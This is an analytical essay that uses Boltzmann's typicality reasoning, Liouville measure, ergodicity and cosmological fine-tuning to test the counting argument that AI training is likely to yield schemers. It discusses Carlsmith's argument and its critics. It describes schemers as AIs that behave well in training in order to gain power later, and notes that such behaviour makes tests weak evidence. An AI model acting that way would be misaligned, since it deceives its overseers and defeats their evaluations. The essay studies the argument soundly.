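# Typicality and fine-tuning arguments in physics as precedents for counting possible AI goals

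## Goal counting and the two physics arguments it resembles

Goal counting is the inference that an AI system will probably have a dangerous goal because most of the goals it could have are dangerous. Two older arguments in physics rely on a similar step from what is true of most possibilities to what is probable. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann explained that gases settle into equilibrium because almost all the arrangements of their molecules look like equilibrium. More recently, physicists and philosophers have argued that the constants of nature and the early state of the universe are improbably suited to life, since almost all the alternatives would have left the universe lifeless. Boltzmann's explanation became part of the foundations of physics, but the argument about life is still disputed, partly because nobody has settled what "improbable" means in it.

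### The argument in premises

Developers train a modern AI system's neural network rather than writing its goals by hand. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the network's numerical parameters in many small steps that tend to raise its score, or reward, on the training tasks. The worry about AI goals arises because networks that score equally well can still differ in what they would do later.

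The most discussed version concerns schemers: AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets it out in four steps, which come to this:

1. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal in order to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, provided that those goals reach beyond the training episode (roughly, the stretch of time over which training rewards behaviour) and that scheming is a good way to serve them.
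3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Suppose the training task is to collect gold coins. A non-schemer that does well must want gold coins within the episode, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer may want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time. Any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, if doing so keeps it in a position to get what it wants later.

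Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the "strict counting argument", and he does not rest his case on it. The move works if SGD is equally likely to select each of the high-reward networks. He doubts that this is a good approximation, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which ones SGD selects. A schemer, for instance, has to use some of its computation to work out when to behave. He compares this to predicting where a man called Bob will eat when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio may matter very little, and someone who does not know his tastes might do better to give each cuisine equal odds than to give each restaurant equal odds.

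Selection can also outweigh a huge ratio of one kind of goal to another. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories produce working cars. In an example with made-up numbers, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) schemer-like goals for every goal of any other kind, and that each step of SGD can halve the set of candidate goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million. The example doesn't show whether SGD does select against schemers.

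Carlsmith relies on a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong account of why training will avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Here the count only makes scheming a hypothesis worth taking seriously. Carlsmith would not give significant weight on the same grounds to the possibility that an AI behaves well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that is one odd goal among countless others. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", but says that something like it accounts for a good part of his overall estimate. That estimate is about 25% that a goal-directed AI, aware of its own situation and trained by standard methods, would turn out to be a schemer. "Substantial weight" is vaguer than "probably", which makes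 it harder to refute but also less informative, since the argument does not settle whether the weight should be 5% or 50%.

The broader claim behind both versions is that only a tiny fraction of the goals a mind could have would leave humans well off, so an AI whose goals nobody has managed to steer will almost certainly have goals outside that fraction. Carlsmith treats this as one of the most basic arguments for expecting AIs to have the wrong goals. He notes that it counts all possible goals, whereas the argument about schemers counts only those that already lead to high reward and so allows for some of the effect of training. The broad claim is therefore more open to the objection that no AI starts from a random point among all possible goals. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the worry about "alien" AIs in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises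 a similar doubt, pointing out that current models learn from a vast amount of human content in pre-training, the first stage of development.

### Measures, shares and the principle of indifference

The word "more" in step 3 needs a definition. One can define it using a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities, so that one can say what share of them has a property. Counting the faces of a die is an example. Three of the six faces are even, so the share of even faces is one half. Turning that share into a probability takes a further assumption, usually the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when one knows of nothing that favours any of them. Under that principle, the chance of rolling an even number is also one half.

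Now take a quantity that varies continuously. A car covers 60 kilometres at a steady speed somewhere between 30 and 60 kilometres per hour, and someone asks how probable it is that the car went faster than 45. Counting is no help, because infinitely many speeds lie on each side of 45. Length will do instead: the stretch from 45 to 60 is half of the whole range, so indifference gives a probability of 1/2. But one can describe the same journey by its duration, which lies between 60 and 120 minutes. A speed above 45 means a duration under 80 minutes, and the stretch from 60 to 80 is a third of that range, so indifference now gives 1/3. The ignorance is the same in both cases, and so is the car. Only the choice of quantity to spread the probability over has changed. (Bertrand's paradox, a classic puzzle about random chords of a circle, turns on the same difficulty.)

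Goals seem to form a continuum, as speeds do, rather than a finite list like the faces of a die. Carlsmith allows for this when he writes of the number "and/or" the measure of goals. He also notes that any given network has a finite number of parameter settings, so a literal count is possible, but it would count networks rather than goals. Many settings can implement the same function, and how many do so may vary enormously between functions. The ratio of schemers to non-schemers among parameter settings could therefore be very different from the ratio among goals.

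Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that coins and dice appear to support it only because people make them to behave that way. If we describe a die more finely, by its orientation in space, indifference predicts that it is as likely to come to rest on a corner as at any other angle, but dice almost never land on a corner. If we describe it more coarsely, any event gets a probability of 50%, since it either happens or doesn't. They also parody the counting argument with one of the same form, which falsely concludes that neural networks only memorise their training data. They reject the hazy version too, because they think it applies the same principle to an ill-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer.

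These examples are strong evidence that indifference cannot justify a conclusion by itself. They are weaker evidence against assigning equal probabilities when something about the case supports doing so. For a fair die, that support comes from the symmetry of the cube, the many tumbles in a hard throw, and people's observations of a great many throws. The lack of any known reason to favour a face is the weakest support for 1/6. The main disagreement between Carlsmith and his critics is whether a count of goals has any comparable support, and physics has examples with and without it.

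### The gas and the fine-tuned universe

For a gas, physicists can say exactly what they are measuring. A microstate is the exact state of every particle, and a macrostate is a set of microstates that look alike at large scale. All the microstates together make up phase space, which has a position and a momentum for each particle, and physicists compare sets of microstates by their volume in it. Nearly all of that volume belongs to one macrostate, equilibrium, in which the molecules are spread evenly through the box. With only 100 molecules, the microstates that have all of them in the left half make up one part in 2<sup>100</sup>, about the ratio in Carlsmith's made-up example, and a litre of air holds more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. Equilibrium is therefore typical, meaning that it holds for all but a very small share of the possibilities under a stated measure. On Boltzmann's account,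 a gas released from one corner spreads out and stays spread out because its motion takes it into the region that fills almost all of phase space.

The second argument concerns the universe as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry calls a theory fine-tuned when it reproduces what we observe only if its parameters lie in an extremely narrow part of the range the theory allows. Life seems to depend on several such parameters. If the strong nuclear force had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, few if any heavier elements would have formed. Much smaller changes would have prevented stars from producing both carbon and oxygen. The early universe also had slight variations in density, of about two parts in 100,000. If they had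 been ten times smaller, gravity could not have gathered matter into galaxies and stars. The physicist Roger Penrose estimated that universes like ours fill one part in 10 to the power 10<sup>123</sup> of the available phase space. Many researchers conclude that conditions so improbable call for an explanation, either a designer or a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with differing laws and constants. According to the entry, it is controversial whether any philosophical account of probability makes sense of "improbable" here.

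Boltzmann predicted that a gas would end up among the majority of its possible arrangements. The fine-tuning argument instead starts from a rare outcome that has already happened, and its rarity is the reason to suspect that something other than chance was at work. Goal counting resembles Boltzmann's argument in predicting that an outcome will belong to the majority. Its space of possibilities is closer to the one in the fine-tuning argument, because nobody has a physical theory of goals that gives the size of each region. The amount of evidence available is somewhere in between, since physicists can observe many gases but only one universe. Developers can train and test many networks, but a schemer is by definition an AI that behaves well in training, so good behaviour on a test is weak evidence about its goals.

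### Who has drawn the comparison

Very few people have compared goal counting to an argument in physics, and those who have did so briefly. One commenter on an internet forum argued that most possible futures are bad for humans, that a system that does not share human values has arbitrary values, and that a highly capable system will steer the future to an arbitrary state, so the result will very probably be bad. The commenter called this "essentially a thermodynamic argument" and likened people who doubt that alignment is hard to people who hope for a perpetual-motion machine of the second kind, which turns heat spontaneously into work. In the commenter's account, such a machine is possible in principle but incomprehensibly improbable.

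The analogy assumes what it needs to establish. A physicist's confidence that perpetual motion is impossible rests on a measure with known properties and a very long record of failed machines, and the comment supplies neither for goals. Instead, it treats "arbitrary" goals, meaning those not deliberately matched to human values, as if they were drawn evenly from all possible values. Others in forum discussions have raised similar objections, and one pointed to the gap in evidence between thermodynamics and claims about AI. Another writer described the dispute as one between an "entropic" pull towards random minds and an opposing pull from training, but later regretted the physics vocabulary when readers found it more confusing than helpful. Carlsmith also mentions a box of gas, but only in a footnote about the meaning of "simple".

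No paper seems to be devoted to the comparison, and the forum remarks concern thermodynamics, not the fine-tuning of the universe. But the physics of equilibrium and the philosophy of fine-tuning each have a large literature, and the lessons for goal counting have to be inferred from those.

### Questions to put to a count

None of the forum remarks includes a procedure for judging a goal count, but the difficulties above suggest six questions. A good answer to a later question can make up for a poor answer to an earlier one. For example, an arbitrary measure does little harm if every reasonable alternative gives the same result, and good direct estimates of what training produces would make the choice of measure much less important.

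1. What justifies the measure? For the die it was symmetry and a record of throws. Someone who counts goals owes a reason for sizing sets of goals in one way and not another.
2. Does the process that produces the outcome follow the measure? A majority matters only if something carries the system into it, and training may favour a minority as Bob may favour Mexican food.
3. Do the shares exist at all? A space of possibilities can have infinite total size, and "nine tenths of it" then means nothing until somebody adds a cut-off or a weighting. A measure with a finite total, whose shares can add up to one, is normalizable.
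4. Would another reasonable measure reverse the answer? The car's chance of having gone faster than 45 moved from 1/2 to 1/3, which would change few decisions. A move from 99% to 1% would change most of them.
5. What does training itself favour? Every training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Where researchers can estimate that bias, an even spread of probability is a poor substitute for it.
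6. How have such counts fared before? People have drawn conclusions from "most possibilities" about gases, about the constants of nature and about neural networks, and in some of these cases later findings allow a comparison with what the count predicted.

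## Finding a measure with a physical justification: the gas in a box

Physicists have an unusually good reason for their choice of measure for a gas in a sealed box. They can name a property of molecular motion that favours volume in phase space over most alternative measures. Philosophers still dispute how much that property justifies. They are debating gases, so any lessons for AI goals are inferences from their debate rather than claims they make.

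### From microstates to entropy

Suppose the box holds N molecules. Each has three coordinates of position and three of momentum (mass times velocity), so a microstate is a list of 6N numbers and phase space has 6N dimensions. An isolated gas keeps the same total energy, so its microstate stays on the energy surface, the set of all points in phase space with that energy.

In 1877 Boltzmann found a way to sort these microstates into macrostates, which Frigg and Werndl (2022), in *Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, set out in detail. He divided the positions and momenta open to a single molecule into small cells of equal size. An arrangement specifies which cell each molecule is in. The large-scale properties of the gas depend only on how many molecules each cell contains, so two arrangements that differ only by swapping molecules belong to the same macrostate. The number of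 arrangements with n<sub>1</sub> molecules in the first cell, n<sub>2</sub> in the second and so on is

N! / (n<sub>1</sub>! × n<sub>2</sub>! × …)

Every arrangement occupies the same volume of phase space, so the number of arrangements in a macrostate gives its relative volume. With four molecules and two cells, the left and right halves of the box, there are 16 arrangements. One has all four molecules on the left, four have three on the left, and six have two on each side.

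Boltzmann's entropy is S = k log V, where V is the macrostate's volume in phase space and k is a constant that sets the units. The logarithm makes the numbers manageable. If someone removes a partition that held the gas in the left half of the box, each of the N molecules has twice as much room, and the available volume of phase space grows by a factor of 2<sup>N</sup>. The entropy grows by only kN log 2, which is proportional to the amount of gas. For 10<sup>20</sup> molecules, Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, puts the volume of equilibrium at around 10 to the power 10<sup>20</sup> times that of a visibly uneven state.

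Boltzmann used these sizes to explain why a gas released from one corner spreads out. According to Goldstein, the gas could stay out of equilibrium for long only if its starting microstate or the law of motion were "ridiculously special." Frigg (2010) objects in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium* that volumes alone do not show where the motion takes the microstate.

The conclusion allows for exceptions. Boltzmann's contemporary Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if every molecule in a spread-out gas reversed its velocity, the gas would gather itself back into the corner. Ernst Zermelo added that nearly every microstate must eventually return close to where it began. Boltzmann accepted both facts. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who concludes that his dice must be loaded because he has never thrown a thousand ones in a row. *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics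 to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior* (2007) recounts that many physicists found such exceptions hard to accept because they expected physical laws to hold always, not just almost always.

### How the majority grows with the number of molecules

We can simplify the gas by recording only which half of the box each molecule is in. There are then 2<sup>N</sup> arrangements of equal size, and only one has every molecule on the left, so "all on the left" has a share of 2<sup>−N</sup>. Each molecule is like a coin that lands left or right, so the standard formulas for coin tosses give the other shares in the table.

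| Molecules | All in the left half | Exactly even split | More than one percentage point from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 8% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10<sup>−3,011</sup> | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 × 10<sup>−301,030</sup> | 0.08% | 5 × 10<sup>−89</sup> |

With N molecules in the box, the number on the left has a standard deviation of half the square root of N, which shrinks as a percentage of N when N grows. With 100 molecules the standard deviation is five percentage points, so most arrangements are more than one point from even. With a million molecules it is 0.05 points, and a departure of one point is 20 standard deviations from the average. With 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, fewer than a litre of air holds, only about one arrangement in 10 to the power 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> is more than one point from even. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*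 (2024) likewise attributes typicality to the very large number of independent quantities that make up the state of such a system.

An exactly even split, however, becomes rarer as molecules are added. Lazarovici (2018), in *On Boltzmann vs. Gibbs and the Equilibrium in Statistical Mechanics*, argues that some critics misunderstood Boltzmann by identifying equilibrium with a perfectly uniform distribution, and so concluded that it does not fill most of phase space. Boltzmann's equilibrium, he says, is a narrow band of distributions that look the same at large scale. By the critics' definition, a gas would be out of equilibrium if the left half had one more molecule than the right.

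Lazarovici also gives an upper bound that does not require an exact count. If N molecules contribute independently to an average, the share of arrangements whose average differs from the expected value by ε or more is at most σ²/(ε²N), where σ² is the variance of a single molecule's contribution. In the example, σ² is 1/4 and ε is 0.01, so the bound is 2,500/N. It is useless for 100 molecules because it exceeds 100%, but it falls to 25% for 10,000 molecules and 0.25% for a million, and the true shares are much smaller.

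These numbers are so extreme because of the independence assumption, which Lazarovici calls crucial and very strong. The assumption fails badly at low temperatures in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. The grid then has two equilibria, one with most magnets pointing up and one with most pointing down, and neither dominates. Frigg and Werndl note a related limit on Boltzmann's own count, which ignores forces between molecules and so works for thin gases but not for liquids and solids.

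### Why physicists measure volume in phase space

The laws of motion give a reason to use position and momentum for molecules, whereas nothing about the journey in the car example favoured speed over duration as the quantity to measure.

The reason is Liouville's theorem. Take any region of phase space and let every microstate in it move as the laws of mechanics require. The region may stretch and twist into a complicated shape, but its volume stays the same. To see why, write H for the energy as a function of all the positions q and momenta p. Each position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q. The rate at which a small region expands is the sum, over all the coordinates, of

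∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) − ∂/∂p (∂H/∂q)

and the two terms cancel because the order of differentiation makes no difference. This unchanging volume is the Liouville measure.

Other descriptions of the same particles can fail this test. Suppose a physicist measured regions by position and kinetic energy instead of position and momentum. As a group of particles fell and sped up, equal differences in momentum would correspond to larger and larger differences in kinetic energy. The region they occupied would grow, although it contained no additional possibilities.

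Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, treats preservation as part of what it means to measure an amount of states, since states do not become more or fewer as they evolve. Goldstein similarly holds that a measure of typicality should have a natural connection to the motion, because what counts as typical should not change with time. He also holds that the measure should be natural, so that people could have agreed on it before considering the phenomenon they want to explain.

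Two of Werndl's examples show how much the preserved measure depends on the motion. Both are rules for moving points around the interval from 0 to 1. The tent map sends x to 2x if x is below 1/2, and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. It preserves ordinary length, so the points it sends to the lower half have a total length of one half. The logistic map sends x to 4x(1 − x). It preserves a measure that gives extra weight to points near 0 and 1, but not length. The points it sends to the lower half have a total length of only 0.29. Werndl uses these examples against the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, who had tried to derive the right measure from the space of possibilities alone. The space is the same in both cases, so no argument of that kind can yield both measures.

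The total measure for the gas is also finite. The walls limit the molecules' positions and the fixed energy limits their momenta, so the energy surface has a finite size and each region of it is a definite fraction of the whole. Without a limit on energy the total would be infinite, a problem that also arises in cosmology. To measure a patch of the surface, physicists take a very thin shell between the energy E and a slightly higher energy, and use the volume of the part over the patch. The molecules' motion preserves this measure too.

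### Whether preservation is enough

Many different measures can pass the test of preservation. Werndl shows this with a system in which nothing ever moves. Every measure on that system is preserved, but the measures differ completely in which sets they make large. A less artificial example is a box of molecules that do not collide with each other. The molecules could bounce back and forth between two opposite walls in a repeating pattern. A measure that puts all its weight on that pattern is also preserved, and under it the typical gas never spreads.

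Badino's *How Typical!* reports a further objection from the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker. They argue that probabilities rest on how often things happen, so we should infer the measure from observed frequencies rather than choose it in advance and read probabilities off it. Badino illustrates the gap between a measure and a probability with a box of coloured balls. Counting the black balls is easy, but the chance of drawing one also depends on how somebody draws. In a passage that Werndl quotes, Hemmo and Shenker add that the probabilities of a gas's starting states need not follow ordinary volume.

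Goldstein defends the measure by claiming less for it. He argues that a measure of typicality only has to identify sets of exceptions small enough to ignore, and that the difference between a size of 1/2 and a size of 3/4 has no meaning for this purpose. If so, the reasonable candidates only have to agree about what is negligible, and the defender does not have to show that phase-space volume is the one true measure. Werndl cites both Goldstein and the philosopher Tim Maudlin for the view that measures which agree in this way are interchangeable. Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, also defend Boltzmann's account against common criticisms and treat typicality as a pattern of reasoning that matters in science generally. Goldstein concedes that a rigorous justification would be extraordinarily difficult, and compares the problem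 to justifying any inference from past to future.

Werndl tries to supply more of the missing link by looking at how experimenters prepare a gas. They cannot control molecules finely enough to make one region of phase space likely and a slightly shifted region unlikely. This idea, which she borrows from David Malament and Sandy Zabell, rules out a preparation that puts all the probability on the repeating pattern of bounces. She then adds two requirements for a typicality measure besides preservation. A set that has negligible probability under every realistic preparation must count as negligible, and a set that counts as typical must be very probable under every realistic preparation. She proves that the standard measure meets these conditions and that any other measure that meets them can replace it in practice.

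Werndl acknowledges that her premises are open to doubt, because people know little about the real distribution of starting states. Critics of Malament and Zabell have pointed out another reason for doubt, which is that the microstate of a gas depends on what its molecules were doing before the experimenter touched the apparatus as well as on the apparatus's settings. Werndl can show that the measure is unique if the gas is ergodic, which roughly means that its motion does not confine it to one part of the energy surface. Mathematicians have proved ergodicity for idealised hard spheres but not for realistic gases.

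Hemmo and Shenker seem right that Liouville's theorem does not by itself turn volumes into probabilities. But for a gas, the defender needs to add only a rough premise about preparation, that nothing steers the molecules towards an extremely small set of microstates. The success of thermodynamics supports this premise. It can be rough because the exceptional sets are so small.

### How far another measure could change the answer

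A simple bound makes this precise. Let μ and ν be two measures, each with a total of one. The density ratio r says how many times more weight ν gives to a possibility than μ does, and suppose that r is never more than K. Let A be a set with share e under μ. To find its share under ν, one adds up r over the whole of A:

ν(A) = ∫<sub>A</sub> r dμ ≤ K × μ(A) = Ke

So if a set of exceptions has share e under one measure, its share under the other is at most K times e, whatever the second measure's other properties.

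In the example with a million molecules, the arrangements more than one percentage point from even have a share of 5 × 10<sup>−89</sup>. Even if a rival measure gave some arrangements 10<sup>80</sup> times as much weight as others, the share of these exceptions could not exceed 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. With 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, the ratio of weights could be as large as 10 to the power 10<sup>17</sup> and the exceptions would still be negligible. Joel Lebowitz, another defender of Boltzmann, describes this kind of robustness in a passage Badino quotes, saying that the main features of macroscopic behaviour do not depend on exactly equal probabilities. A majority of 99% is much less robust, because the exceptions start with a share of 1% and the bound would allow them a share of 100% if the ratio were only 100.

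Density ratios can grow quickly, however. Suppose a rival measure gives each molecule a 51% chance of being on the left, independently of the others. This multiplies the weight of the arrangement with every molecule on the left by 1.02 for each molecule, or by about 10<sup>8,600</sup> for a million molecules. The typical split is now 51 to 49, and arrangements more than one percentage point from even rise from 5 × 10<sup>−89</sup> of the total weight to about one half. A small bias that acts on every part of a system can overcome a majority that would survive an enormous bias towards a few particular arrangements. In a real gas, such a bias would need a physical cause. For example, a force that pulled every molecule to the left would change the energy surface and make the equilibrium itself denser on that side.

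Many mathematical results about typicality establish only which sets have size zero, and two measures can share all of those sets while giving different sizes to almost every other set. For example, suppose one measure spreads a weight of one evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so that the first millionth of the interval has one millionth of the weight. A second measure puts 99.9999% of the weight evenly on that first millionth and spreads the remainder evenly over the rest. The same sets have size zero under both measures, but the first millionth is negligible under the first measure and has nearly all the weight under the second. This matters for a gas because the uneven states of a finite number of molecules have a small but nonzero volume.

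Werndl therefore adds a stricter condition to the one about sets of measure zero. Any set that is very small under one measure must also be very small under the other, with stated limits on both sizes. A cap on the ratio of the two densities is sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, the logistic map preserves a measure whose density relative to ordinary length rises without limit near 0 and 1. Even so, a set of length 1% has at most about 9% of the weight under that measure, and a set of length one in a million has at most about 0.09%.

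### Typicality and ignorance

A gas's behaviour depends on its microstate and the laws of motion, not on what anyone knows about it. The gas would spread in exactly the same way if somebody found out the position and momentum of every molecule. Goldstein calls it preposterous to suppose that what people know could affect how a gas behaves, and the philosopher David Albert is known for making the same point about why milk mixes into coffee. Goldstein therefore rejects the view that the large majorities of microstates are relevant because we cannot tell which microstate is the real one and so should treat them all alike.

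The spreading would also still be typical. Typicality is a fact about how the actual microstate compares with the others the gas could have had. The outcome does not depend on the details of the starting microstate, since nearly any other in the same macrostate would have led to it. A probability based on indifference instead describes what someone should believe given what they know, so it can change when they learn something, even if the gas stays the same.

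We can make both kinds of statement about AI. "Nearly every way this training run could have gone would have produced a schemer" is a claim about training, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone knows. "We know of no reason why training would avoid schemers, so we should take the possibility seriously" is a claim about evidence, as is Carlsmith's hazy counting argument. His argument may be a sensible way to reach a rough estimate when there is little evidence, but it does not justify the confidence that physicists have in thermodynamics.

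### What a goal count would need

A similar count for AI would have to use the equivalent of microstates. A microstate specifies everything about a gas, and the nearest equivalent in a neural network is a full list of its numerical parameters. A goal is more like a macrostate, since many such lists may share it. Counting goals one by one is then like giving every macrostate of a gas equal weight, which produces absurd results. A million molecules can divide between the two halves of a box in 1,000,001 ways if one counts only how many are on the left. About 98% of those divisions are more than one percentage point from even, so weighting them equally would imply that gases are nearly always visibly lopsided. Even if most goals would make an AI a schemer, nobody knows whether most parameter settings would.

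The result also depends on where the boundary of the favourable region lies. In the million-molecule gas, exactly even splits make up 0.08% of the arrangements, while splits within one percentage point of even make up almost all of them. If a "safe" goal must match human values perfectly, safe goals will be a vanishing fraction of the total under almost any measure of a continuous space. That would be about as informative as the rarity of perfectly even gases. The claim that safe goals are rare becomes interesting only if "safe" allows for some harmless differences, and the person making the count has to say how much difference is allowed and why a goal outside that limit would be dangerous.

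A measure of parameter settings would then need some connection to training. Liouville's theorem does not provide one, because training does not preserve volume. Suppose a network had a single parameter θ, its error was θ²/2, and each step of training reduced θ by a tenth. Every starting value would move towards zero, and after 100 steps an interval of starting values would have shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its length. Real training is far more complicated, but it too is designed to push networks towards low error. The volume of a region of parameter space therefore lacks the physical justification that phase-space volume has for a gas.

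The starting points of training offer a better parallel. Programmers usually set a network's initial parameters at random, from a known distribution that they choose. That distribution is a measure with a real physical basis, so we can ask a well-defined question about what share of the possible random starts and random data orders leads to a schemer. Counting goals can't answer this question, because the answer depends on what training does with each start.

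Finally, a goal count would need exceptions so rare that they would stay rare under a reasonable change of measure. In the gas, the extreme numbers come from a vast number of molecules that behave almost independently. A similar argument about goals might suppose that a safe goal has 100 separate features and that training gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The share of outcomes with every feature right would then be 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. But if all the features came from the same data, they might tend to be right or wrong together. If getting one right always meant getting them all right, the share would be one half. Even if the features were independent, a training method that got each of them right 99% of the time would raise the share to 37%, which corresponds to a density ratio of about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> in the bound. These figures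 are invented, like those in Carlsmith's example of repeated halving, and they likewise suggest that a ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> to one gives a counting argument little protection unless somebody can also show a limit to how strongly training favours each feature.

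## Showing that the process reaches the majority

A gas released from one corner of a box starts in a very small region of phase space. Equilibrium fills almost all the rest, but its size alone does not show that the molecules' motion will carry the gas there. The philosopher Roman Frigg raised this objection to Boltzmann's modern defenders in two papers. In *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, Frigg (2009) found one version of their explanation promising. In the second paper, a year later, he concluded that no version succeeded as it stood.

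### Why size alone is not enough

Werndl's system in which nothing ever moves also illustrates Frigg's objection. If the molecules of a gas behaved this way, the macrostates would have exactly the sizes that Boltzmann calculated, but a gas in the left half of the box would stay there forever. Energy can also fail to spread when everything keeps moving. In Frigg's example of unconnected oscillators, such as weights on separate springs, each weight keeps the energy it started with.

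Jos Uffink, another philosopher of physics, gives an example that holds for any law of motion. The path a microstate traces through phase space is a curve with no volume, so nearly all points lie off it, yet the microstate never leaves it. Frigg makes the general point that typical states do not attract atypical ones.

### Three explanations under one name

Frigg found that defenders of typicality had offered three explanations without clearly separating them.

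The boldest typicality argument is that a gas reaches equilibrium simply because nearly all microstates in its phase space are equilibrium microstates. The physicist Nino Zanghì wrote that this majority makes equilibrium "inevitable". A law under which nothing moves refutes that claim, because a gas that started out of equilibrium would stay out of it.

In another explanation, Goldstein and Lebowitz claimed that, within any macrostate, the share of microstates that violate the second law of thermodynamics shrinks exponentially as the number of molecules grows. This is at least a claim about where microstates go, but Frigg objects that the argument for it again starts from the sizes of the macrostates. Equilibrium could fill almost all of phase space even if most microstates in the smaller macrostates were heading for still lower entropy.

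Simple models give mixed evidence on this. The Kac ring behaves as Goldstein and Lebowitz expect. It is a circle of balls, each black or white, with markers on some of the links between neighbouring places. At each step every ball moves one place round and changes colour if it crosses a marker. Suppose all the balls start black and a tenth of the links have markers. In a large ring, for most placements of the markers, the excess of black over white shrinks by about a fifth at each step, so after ten steps about 55% of the balls are black. (After two full circuits, though, every ball has crossed every marker twice and is black again.) For another model, the baker's gas, Frigg reports numerical results suggesting that microstates heading for higher entropy are not typical within the low-entropy macrostates, because their share falls short of the overwhelming majority that Goldstein and Lebowitz's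 claim requires.

The remaining explanation adds a premise about the law of motion. Frigg finds this explanation in Goldstein's remark about "ridiculously special" laws and starting microstates. The argument is that equilibrium fills most of phase space and the gas's law is typical, so typical starting microstates lead to equilibrium. Goldstein and Zanghì told Frigg that they had meant something like this and would not accept the other two explanations. It is hard to say what makes a law typical.

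### A chain that did not settle down

Intuition is a poor guide to which laws are special. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of a few dozen masses joined by springs. If each spring's force is exactly proportional to its stretch, the chain vibrates in separate patterns called modes, like the overtones of a guitar string. Energy in one mode then stays there. The group made the force depart slightly from proportionality so that the modes could exchange energy, and started the chain with all its energy in the lowest mode.

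They expected the energy to spread until every mode had a similar share, since most of the chain's possible states have energy in many modes. Instead, the energy passed among a few of the lowest modes, and then all but a few per cent of it returned to the first. The chain's parts were connected and its law did not seem special, but for as long as the group watched, it did not reach the kind of state that makes up most of its possible states.

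### The reply from typical starting points

Lazarovici and Reichert think that critics have attacked a claim Boltzmann's defenders need not make. On their account, reaching equilibrium is typical in the sense that nearly all the microstates in the gas's starting macrostate lead to it. The sizes of the macrostates help to explain this, but only together with some general features of the motion. They also see typicality as continuous with Boltzmann's H-theorem, his earlier argument that collisions between molecules drive a gas towards equilibrium, rather than as an alternative to it.

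This answers the objection to the boldest explanation, because the explanation no longer rests on the count alone. It now also depends on whether the general features are present, and the chain of springs shows how hard that can be to judge by inspection. For ordinary gases, much of the confidence that a general argument about motion fails to provide comes from long experience of watching them spread.

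### Ergodic motion and a second count

Frigg later worked with Charlotte Werndl on a more exact condition. A system is ergodic if, for any region A of its energy surface,

fraction of time spent in A → share of the surface that A fills

as the time grows without limit, for every starting point except a set of size zero. Take the gas of a million molecules in which microstates more than one percentage point from an even split have a share of 5 × 10<sup>−89</sup>. If that gas were ergodic, it would spend only that fraction of its time so far from even. Ergodicity thus supplies the link that Frigg had found missing, by turning sizes into lengths of time.

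Ergodicity is a demanding condition, though. In *Explaining thermodynamic-like behaviour in terms of epsilon-ergodicity* (2011), Frigg and Werndl proposed a weaker one. A system is epsilon-ergodic if it is ergodic except on a region that makes up at most a very small fraction ε of the energy surface. In *Demystifying Typicality* (2012), they argued that this property is itself typical of the laws that govern gases.

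Frigg and Werndl wanted to say that most laws have the property, but they could not use the usual method because the space of possible laws, unlike the energy surface of a gas in a box, has no suitable measure with a finite total. They instead used topology, the study of which things are near which others, and counted two laws as close if the forces between molecules, and the way those forces vary with distance, are nearly the same in both. They called a set of laws negligible if it is "meagre", meaning that it combines a list of sets that each leave a gap in every neighbourhood, however small. The fractions are a meagre set of numbers, for example, because one can list them one by one.

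So the reply does add another count, and its rule for what is negligible differs from the one for microstates. The two rules can even conflict. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 can be divided into a meagre set of length one and a remainder of length zero. The meagre set then contains nearly every number as measured by length, yet it is negligible under the topological rule. The reply faces a further difficulty because a theorem of Lawrence Markus and Kenneth Meyer implies that ergodic laws are meagre among all smooth laws of a certain broad kind.

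Frigg and Werndl avoid much of this trouble by narrowing the class of laws. They consider only small variations on the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula for the energy of two molecules at a distance r:

U(r) = 4α((ρ/r)<sup>12</sup> − (ρ/r)<sup>6</sup>)

Here α sets the strength of the attraction and ρ is the distance at which the energy is zero. The molecules repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly further out. Measurements on argon, krypton and several other gases fit the formula well. No experiment can show that the formula is exactly right, so Frigg and Werndl want a property that still holds if it is slightly wrong.

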